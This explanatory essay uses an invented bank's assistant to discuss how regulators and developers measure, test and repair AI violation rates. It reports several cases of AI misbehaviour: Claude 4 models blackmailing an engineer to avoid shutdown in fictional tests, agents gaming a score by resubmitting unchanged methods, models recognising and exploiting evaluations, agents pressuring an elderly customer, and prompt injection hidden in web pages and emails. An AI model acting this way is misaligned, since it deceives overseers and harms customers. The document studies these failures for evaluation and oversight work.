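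### What bank examiners look for

The supervisors who inspect US banks have had written guidance since 2011 on the statistical models that banks use, for example to estimate loan losses. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, share this work. They replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026.

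Much of the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* would work well for violation rates. It describes outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened and considers changing the model if the errors exceed the bank's own performance thresholds. It also recommends monitoring after launch and validation by people independent enough to object. However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance doesn't cover the invented bank's assistant. The guidance is also not enforceable. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices.

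In November the OCC (2026) published a framework for examining generative and agentic AI, which US agencies now call "Super Intelligence". Its main principle is that controls should be stronger where failure or misuse would have worse consequences, however simple the technology. An agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework has four illustrative risk tiers but no mandatory scoring formula, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). The OCC includes red teaming and testing with model judges among the kinds of evidence that controls work. It created no new requirements and told examiners that banks needn't assess themselves against the framework.

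Supervisors therefore apply the duties proportionately, but the underlying laws are unchanged. The OCC warns specifically about false statements on fees, rates and account status. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that such errors could count as unfair or deceptive practices. The hypothetical bank has no figure for these errors. It sent 300 ordinary questions about matters such as card fees and found no violations, but none of the four prohibitions in its policy covers inventing a fee. An examiner who accepted every number in the bank's report could still have to ask for another test that covers these errors.

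Examiners currently ask more about control than about rates. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, reports that the three agencies ask banks what limits they place on their AI agents, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, whether the bank can trace the agents' decisions afterwards, and how it would shut them down. The invented bank could answer some of these questions with its filter's miss rate on fraud, 12 of 60. An examiner would learn more about the control from that figure than from the 3.0% for the whole system.

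### How a finding is closed

If an examiner finds a deficiency, she can issue a "matter requiring attention". The OCC has traditionally written these in five parts: the concern, its cause, its consequence, the corrective action, and the bank's commitment to carry it out. The invented bank's violation rate and severity grades would help describe the concern and the consequence. She would need the breakdown by failing component to identify the cause, because "the assistant gave unlicensed advice" describes the problem without explaining it.

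The bank then makes the correction, its internal auditors usually check it, and the examiner closes the matter once she has confirmed that the correction works and has lasted. With ordinary software, she might look at one retest. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC thinks a single validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary or whose behaviour changes with updates. An examiner could reasonably ask the hypothetical bank for several monthly samples, with the number of trials set in advance.

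The bank may also have to remedy harm to customers. Under the OCC's framework, this can mean identifying everyone affected, assessing the harm to each person and having an independent party verify that the work is complete. A prevalence estimate gives only the approximate number of people to find. Suppose the bank sends 5,000 replies to investment questions in a month, and about 300 are violations. A judge that flags 90% of violations and 1% of acceptable replies would flag 270 violations and 47 acceptable replies. Staff can easily read those 317 replies, but they would miss about 30 affected customers in the other 4,683. The examiner can at least tell from the estimate of 300 that a list of 270 is incomplete.

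Examiners may now find it harder to issue such criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, asked the agencies in October 2026 to withdraw recent policies that raise the threshold for issuing and escalating it. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has asked for comments on its technology examinations, including how it balances risk management against material financial harm. If examiners have to show that harm would be material, a single bad transcript will rarely be enough, and they will have little other evidence if the bank never measured its violation rate.

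### Threat-led penetration tests

EU supervisors also use threat-led penetration testing. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, the more important financial firms normally undergo a test every three years. Researchers first study who might attack the firm and how. A red team then spends at least 12 weeks attacking the live systems behind the firm's critical functions, without telling the staff who defend them. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test and can stop it if something goes wrong, or give the attackers a "leg-up", such as a login, if they get stuck.

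After the attack, the red team and the defenders each write a report and replay the main steps together. The firm then writes a remediation plan that gives the root cause of each shortcoming, the planned repair, its priority and the person responsible. Finally, the supervisor attests that the test met DORA's requirements, but does not certify that the firm is secure.

DORA does not require a success rate, which would mean little because the whole campaign is a single adaptive trial. The leg-ups, or help given to the red team, are more informative. A red team that reached customer accounts unaided has found a worse problem than one that needed a login and a map of the network, even though both reports would list the same proven failure.

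The invented bank's assistant would be part of such a test only if it supported a critical function or gave attackers a way into one. If the red team extracted account data through it, the bank would have a record of how the attack worked and a flaw to fix. It would still need repeated trials to show that the fix worked.

### Aithos' test of agents on EU law

In May 2026, Aithos, a Dutch non-profit research foundation, published results from tests of AI agents directly against legal provisions. It placed 12 models in simulated workplaces and gave them tasks they could complete only by breaking a provision of the GDPR or the AI Act. The tests covered ten scenarios, one per provision, with more than 3,000 runs. In each run, another model played the user and pressured the agent. Three model judges then read the conversation and the text of the law and decided whether the agent had complied.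 People, including lawyers, reviewed the verdicts and corrected them where necessary.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, complied in 54% of runs. Raconteur gives 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 38% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lowest score was 7%. Every model failed every run of two scenarios, one about selling upgrades to a confused elderly customer and the other about inferring employees' emotions.

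These two scenarios limit the averages. If all ten carry equal weight, no model could have scored above 80%, and Claude Opus 4.7 must have complied in about two thirds of runs on the other eight. The number of runs also makes the test look broader than it is. If spread evenly, the 3,000 runs come to 25 for each model in each scenario. That is enough to show that a model nearly always fails a particular scenario, but one scenario is a very small sample of the ways an agent could break a provision.

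A newer model soon overtook the leader. MolTrust (2026), a company blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 led the public ranking on 8 June with 63%.

*AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) describes the result in terms a lawyer would hesitate to use. An agent can't be fined, and Aithos itself notes that liability falls on the organisation that provides or deploys it. Kevin Schawinski, who runs an AI governance company, told Raconteur that a language model "is not a lawful or unlawful thing". He has a commercial interest in that view, but it fits how the laws work. In the upgrade scenario, the instructions told the agent to try to sell upgrades to all customers, so in a real case a regulator would first ask who wrote those instructions.

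The simulations also leave out some of what a regulator has to prove. The AI Act bans exploiting a person's age only if this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. One agent told the customer that her daughter might contribute the extra €13 for an upgrade. Consumer law may well prohibit this, but a court might not regard €13 as significant harm.

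The emotion scenario has a more serious problem. A team lead asked the agent for an overview of employees' engagement based on workplace communications, which Raconteur describes as emails. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission interpreted the ban on inferring emotions at work as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns, and gave sentiment analysis of written text as an example of what the ban doesn't cover. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the GDPR might still prohibit the analysis. But on the Commission's reading, all the models failed for conduct that this ban doesn't cover. Human review of the verdicts wouldn't fix this, because the problem is in the criterion.

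Some provisions may be too vague to assess with any criterion. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, an article on an older study that scored models against the Act, reports that the study's researchers considered the requirements on explainability and human oversight too ambiguous to measure reliably.

The 54% is not the share of real tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 complies with the law, and Aithos warns against reading it that way. Nobody had told the agents to obey the law, and the simulated user could read their private reasoning to find effective pressure. Counts of real outputs, such as the estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced, would give a regulator better evidence of actual breaches.

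The results are much stronger evidence about a proportionate duty. After May 2026, a company that puts one of these models into customer service with instructions to sell can't easily claim that pressure on vulnerable customers was unforeseeable. A regulator could ask it to rerun the published scenario with its own instructions and filters in place. If the agent still pressured the customer in all 25 runs, the company would have to explain why it had launched the agent. If the agent didn't pressure the customer in any of them, the regulator would have some evidence that the company's measures worked, although the true rate in that scenario could still be as high as 11%.

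### Numerical thresholds and their faults

A regulator could avoid many of these arguments by setting a maximum violation rate. Companies would know what they had to achieve, and an official couldn't treat two similar companies differently. The AI Act already does part of this for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Once the Act's requirements for these systems apply, developers will have to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the Act lets developers choose the numbers.

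Companies might train their systems to pass the evaluations, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution only while it lasted. US regulators exposed this in 2015. With AI, this could happen without the developer intending it, since Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise evaluations and to exploit loopholes in them.

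Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer, however. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how someone might be evaluating them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, but those with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. If that holds more widely, a regulator can trust a ranking of several models, or one product's trend, more than whether a rate is above or below a fixed threshold.

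Companies can also pass by choosing an easy test set. If the limit were 2%, the invented bank would fail with 60 violations in 2,000 outputs, or 3%. It could add 400 questions about opening hours, send each five times, and report 60 in 4,000, or 1.5%. Less obviously, it could test only single questions. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that an Anthropic paper from November 2026 argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave as a conversation develops. A bank that left out longer conversations would get a lower rate without misreporting anything. A regulator would also need a limit on over-refusal to stop companies from passing by refusing more.

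The hardest fault to repair is that thresholds can penalize the companies that test most thoroughly. Suppose two banks use the same assistant, which discloses customer data in 0.4% of outputs, and the regulator investigates any bank that reports a disclosure. If outputs are independent, a bank that tests 500 outputs has an 87% chance of finding at least one disclosure, while a bank that tests 50 has an 18% chance. The regulator will therefore probably investigate the more careful bank and not the other, which gives companies an incentive to test less. They would also have an incentive to ask gentler questions, because more provocative ones raise a chatbot's failure rate, as Perez and colleagues found.

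A regulator can reverse some of this by applying the limit to the upper bound instead of the measured rate. With no violations in 50 independent outputs, the careless bank's upper bound is 5.8%. If the careful bank found two in 500, its bound is about 1.3%. Neither passes a 1% limit, but the careless bank is now much further from passing and can improve its position only by testing more. This works for a fixed test but not for a red team searching for new failures, because the team's success rate mostly reflects its skill.

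Regulators could therefore keep the two kinds of evidence apart. They could apply a limit only to a test that they control, with private prompts that they replace regularly. They could treat failures that a company finds in its own search the way DORA treats penetration test results, by requiring the company to identify the cause and fix the problem by a deadline. The FDIC's request for comments raises the related problem of how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of technology from controlled experimentation. A company would still be liable for breaking an absolute ban in real use. But if it also risked a penalty for every violation found in testing, its lawyers would have good reason to advise a smaller test.

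Even on a private test, a limit is probably better as a trigger for closer inspection than as the definition of a breach. The AI Act's figure of 10^25 calculations works roughly like this. Exceeding it brings extra duties, but a developer can still argue that its model doesn't present the systemic risks the Act presumes. If the invented bank exceeded a 2% limit used this way, an examiner would ask for the breakdown and treat 60 unlicensed share tips differently from 60 leaked account balances.

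## From the breakdown to the repair

An examiner asks the hypothetical bank for its breakdown to learn how serious the violations are, and the bank's engineers need the same breakdown to decide what to repair first.

### Ranking the repairs

A simple way to rank repairs is to multiply three numbers: how often the fault occurs, how much harm it does, and how easy it is to repair. Suppose the bank grades its investment and credit violations as minor (1 point each), its fraud violations as serious (3), and its two disclosures of customer data as critical (10). It scores ease of repair as 3 for a few days' work, 2 for a few weeks' work, and 1 for anything that depends on the model's developer.

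| Repair (invented bank) | Violations | Severity points | Ease | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the filter | 14 | 47 | 2 | 94 |
| Replace outdated documents | 24 | 24 | 3 | 72 |
| Add missing instructions | 12 | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| Retrain the model | 10 | 31 | 1 | 31 |

Replacing the documents would remove the most violations, up to 24 of 60, which would cut the rate to 1.8% at best. Fixing the filter is a higher priority because 12 of its 14 misses involve fraud.

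However, the order depends on severity points that somebody at the bank guessed. If a fraud violation is worth 2 points instead of 3, the documents come first, with 72 to the filter's 70. If a critical violation is worth 100 instead of 10, the model moves from last place to second. Because the ranking changes this easily, it is a starting point for discussion, and the bank should try several plausible sets of points before relying on it.

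The frequencies are also questionable because they come from a test in which a quarter of the prompts were about fraud. With the frequencies expected in real use, the documents would score about 700 and the filter about 50. Those frequencies would be a sensible basis for ranking accidents, but not deliberate fraud.

The two data disclosures contribute only 30 of the 233 points in the table, although the manager would stop the launch over either one. The bank should take them out of the ranking and fix them first. If the server lets the assistant retrieve only the logged-in customer's account, the assistant has no other customer's balance to disclose, and the bank may not need to change the filter or the model.

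Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, sorts types of AI weakness by frequency and severity. Its report *The AI Pentesting Pulse* puts disclosure of sensitive information (6.2% frequency, 28% severity) in the "danger zone" and calls insecure output handling (10.2% frequency, 24.4% severity), where other software trusts the model's text without checking it, a "nuisance". Multiplying frequency by severity would rank insecure output handling higher. The severity figure seems to be the share of findings that testers rated high-risk, and that share is unreliable for rare types. Model theft and insecure plugins have the highest severity, 50%, but a frequency of 0.5%. In a set of 400 findings, that would be two findings, one of them high-risk.

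### What the bank can repair itself

| Failing component | Repair | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated document | Withdraw or correct the page, and give every page an expiry date | The bank |
| Missing instruction | Write the instruction | The bank |
| Filter miss | Add a rule, make the filter stricter, or retrain it | The bank, or the supplier if the bank rents the filter |
| Model ignored an instruction | Retrain the model | The developer, or the bank if it runs an open model |

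A bank that rents its model can still work around the model's faults. It can send questions about investments to an employee, limit what the assistant can do, or put examples of good replies in the instructions.

Putting worked examples in a model's instructions may be a weak substitute for retraining it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated agent that repairs safety failures in language models. One failure was sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. With 20 examples in its instructions, a small open model still failed in 35% of cases of a kind it hadn't seen, compared with 5.3% after retraining. A larger model might make better use of the examples.

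Retraining can also make a model worse. When the researchers retrained a second model with the settings they had chosen for this one, the second model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 46% to 12%. A bank that retrains an open model therefore has to check much more than whether the fault was repaired.

Companies may leave so many AI weaknesses open partly because they depend on developers to fix them. Cobalt reports that its customers resolved 38.4% of the high-risk findings from penetration tests of AI systems in its 2026 data, compared with 77.3% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer attributes the low rate largely to faults in the models, which security staff often can't fix. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting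 AI onto their products* also cites a shortage of people who understand both security and AI, and young projects that lack established procedures. A breakdown of findings by failing component would show how many of the open ones are waiting for a developer.

The data come from Cobalt, a vendor that benefits if companies worry about untested AI, although an outside research firm, the Cyentia Institute, analysed them. The records cover more than 2,700 organisations, but all were Cobalt's customers and may not be typical.

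The median time to resolve a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days to 36, while the share resolved went up by 17 percentage points. Cobalt thinks companies had started on harder repairs, which is plausible. If the median covers only resolved findings, a company that fixes the easy ones and ignores the rest will have a low median.

### Sending the same prompts again

Suppose the invented bank replaces its documents, adds the missing instructions and corrects the filter, but does not change the model. Its testers then send the same 400 prompts, five times each, and again count a prompt as failing if any of its five replies is a violation.

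| Invented bank | Passes after the repairs | Fails after the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before (376 prompts) | 373 | 3 |
| Failed before (24 prompts) | 15 | 9 |

The number of failing prompts has halved, from 24 to 12 of 400. To find out whether this could be chance, the testers can use McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts whose result changed. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a paper that uses the test to compare two ways of writing formal specifications, calls these changes "fixes" and "breaks". The bank has 15 fixes and 3 breaks. If the repairs had made no difference, each of the 18 changes would be equally likely to be either, like the toss of a coin. The exact two-sided p-value is twice the chance of three or fewer heads in 18 tosses:

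- p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816) / 2^18 ≈ 0.008

A test that treated the two runs as unrelated would compare 24 of 400 with 12 of 400 and give a p-value of about 0.04. That test is weaker because it does not account for both runs using the same prompts.

If the testers reran only the 24 prompts that had failed, to save money, they would miss the three breaks and might mistake luck for a repair. Even without a repair, a prompt that draws a violation in 20% of replies has a 33% chance of passing five times in a row. In the full run, prompts that fail only occasionally can switch in either direction, and McNemar's test accounts for both.

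Even changes that look harmless sometimes cause breaks. *FutureBench* (2026) measures how often models adopt a false answer from a passage they have been given. For one model, DeepSeek-V3, a "Passage-first" instruction changed the result on 27 of 902 questions, making 22 worse and 5 better (p = 0.002). Telling the invented bank's assistant to rely on the document store, so that it stops making things up, might similarly make any outdated leaflet more harmful.

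The bank should also repeat the test after changes other than repairs, because they can undo a repair. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model version, the instructions, the retrieval method or a large part of the documents changes.

Researchers differ on what to calculate from such a run. *RADE* (2026) proposes the share of requests for which the type of outcome changed, for example from an answer to a refusal. If the bank counted changes between pass and fail, its share would be 18 of 400, or 4.5%. The engineers can use this to find which conversations to read, but some results would change even if nobody had altered the system, so it's hard to say what share is too high. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) therefore recommends testing whether breaks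 outnumber fixes, using a one-sided McNemar's test. In its experiments, this test could detect a drop in accuracy as small as 0.3%.

### Prompts the engineers have not seen

The bank's engineers read the 24 failing prompts while they worked on the repairs. Because one prompt was about a pension, they may have written an instruction that covers pensions and forgotten about inheritances.

Anthropic found that, in fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. To repair this, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resisted similar temptations (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). Its average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training replies also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

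They then trained the model on conversations quite different from the test cases, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. This improved the results on the original tests as much as training on cases like those in the tests had, with about a twenty-eighth of the training text. It also improved the model's behaviour in a broader automated assessment, which the earlier training had not done. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect.

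For the retest, the invented bank's testers could write 400 new prompts, keep them from the engineers, and send them to both the old and the new release. They need to include the old release because the new prompts might be easier than the original ones. Suppose 25 prompts fail with the old release and 19 with the new one, which fixes 10 of the old failures but adds 4 others. The p-value is 0.18, so the bank has little evidence that its repairs help with prompts the engineers hadn't read. A larger set might show a small improvement, but detecting one would take thousands of prompts.

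Prompts close to the original failures are useful too. Canesse and Le Bail (2026), in *PatchBench*, collected 400 confirmed failures from eight open models as targets for repair. They surround each one with three kinds of new prompt, which the bank could imitate for the customer who asked where to put her pension:

- **Same harmful aim, different wording:** which fund should she choose for an inheritance?
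- **Same structure, harmless:** where should she send her pension form?
- **Same key words, harmless:** what is a pension fund?

The repair is too narrow if the new release still fails on the first kind, and too broad if it declines the other two, in which case the bank has replaced violations with over-refusals.

The bank also needs to repeat its general check on over-refusal. The old release declined 30 of 200 permitted questions. Suppose the new one declines 12 more but answers 4 that the old one had declined, for a total of 38, or 19%. The bank should set a maximum rate and show that the new release's true rate is below it. With a maximum of 20%, the new release would fail, because 38 of 200 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 24%. The p-value for the change is 0.08, but the bank can't use "no significant increase" as its standard, because a release would be more likely to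 pass with a smaller test.

### When to close a finding

A penetration tester closes a finding when her demonstration no longer works. To close a finding about a rate, the bank needs a target and enough trials to show that the rate is below it. McNemar's test can't do this, since it shows only that the new release is better than the old one. With 12 failures in 400 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.8%, which supports a target of 5% but not one of 4%. This result applies only to prompts the engineers had already seen.

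Zhang, Sleight and Benton aimed for a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on tests of general ability, with as few wrongful refusals as possible. The failure rate after retraining was 5.3%, which narrowly missed the first target.

The invented bank could write down its own conditions before the engineers start:

- **Customer data:** the server refuses every request for another customer's account, and each prompt that drew a disclosure draws none in 59 further replies.
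- **Fraud:** at most one of 473 new, unrelated prompts leads to a violation, which supports a claim of "under 1%".
- **Over-refusal:** the upper bound is below 20% of permitted questions.

A few requests are enough to check the server, because it's an ordinary program. The 59 replies are for testing the model. If none of them discloses data, the model's chance of disclosing data on that prompt is probably below 5%.

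If the assistant fails, the engineers will change something and ask for another test. The testers then need new prompts and a record of every attempt. An unrepaired assistant with a 5% chance of passing one retest has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

### Anthropic's automated repairs

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study in which AI agents tried to do the model developer's part of this work. The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and disclosure of private information, and assigned each to a team of five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The models to be repaired were small and openly available.

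An agent read earlier research, wrote a training program and ran it for about half an hour. A separate evaluator then tested the retrained model on three to five public benchmarks for that failure. The agents could see one another's scores and kept trying for up to 48 hours. The score for each benchmark was:

- Share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The invented bank's pass rate rose from 94% to 97% of prompts, closing half the gap to 100%. A system that improved from 40% to 70% would also have closed half the gap, but it would still fail on three prompts in ten. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. An agent therefore couldn't make up for neglecting one kind of attack by doing very well on another.

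The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark for each failure completely hidden. They rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This check could still miss a moderate loss, and in the main experiments it didn't test for over-refusal.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method also improved the model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods the researchers selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced nearly all of the failures in simulated multi-turn conversations. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. The bank could see the same result if one author wrote all of its test prompts.

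The agents also did better than proposals from 28 experienced human researchers. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result and because each agent team's figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both problems.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, much as a company might retest an assistant until it passes.

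In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same automated audit that produced these figures, so the early version might do worse on a new audit.

The study covers failures that already had good public tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that without a benchmark, the agents have nothing to improve. For a bank's own rules, somebody would have to write the criteria and the prompts first.

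### Rates published before and after a repair

Developers sometimes publish the results of their repairs. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the August version. On conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. Most other results also improved, but a few got slightly worse. For example, the share of acceptable replies on extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, which may be due to chance.

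The same repair showed a smaller improvement on measures other than the automated test. On that test, unacceptable replies fell by about 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that unacceptable replies fell by 65% in difficult mental health conversations in real use. Clinicians who rated 677 replies found 39% fewer undesired ones, though they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. They also disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time.

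The results probably differ partly because OpenAI built the automated test from cases its existing models had handled badly. The August version was bound to do poorly on them, just as the invented bank's old release would on the 24 prompts it had failed. The estimate from real use is probably the best guide to what users experienced.

OpenAI's later announcement, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports that safe responses improved by 52% in cases where a user might harm others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. It gives only the size of the improvements, so, as with Anthropic's 55% drop in blocked requests, a reader can't tell the resulting rate. OpenAI also checked for side effects and found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the new feature.

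In August 2025, Anthropic reported that new safeguards for Claude's browser agent, which can click and type on websites, had cut the success rate of attacks hidden in web pages and emails from 23.6% to 11.2%. The test had 123 cases, according to Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, who called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". Willison was judging whether the agent was safe enough to use without supervision, rather than whether it had improved.

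By 2026 no attack in the original test succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, but this showed only that the models could resist those attacks. Anthropic retired the test and switched to stronger attacks from professional red teamers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, without extra safeguards, the new attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Claude Opus 5.

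In the newer figures, replacing the model lowered the rate much more than the best safeguards of November 2025 did, which brought Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%. With Opus 5, current detectors for hidden instructions and a classifier that checks each action lowered the rate from 3.8% to zero. These rates count only attacks that reached the model, and Anthropic does not say how many did, so readers can't calculate an upper bound for the zero.
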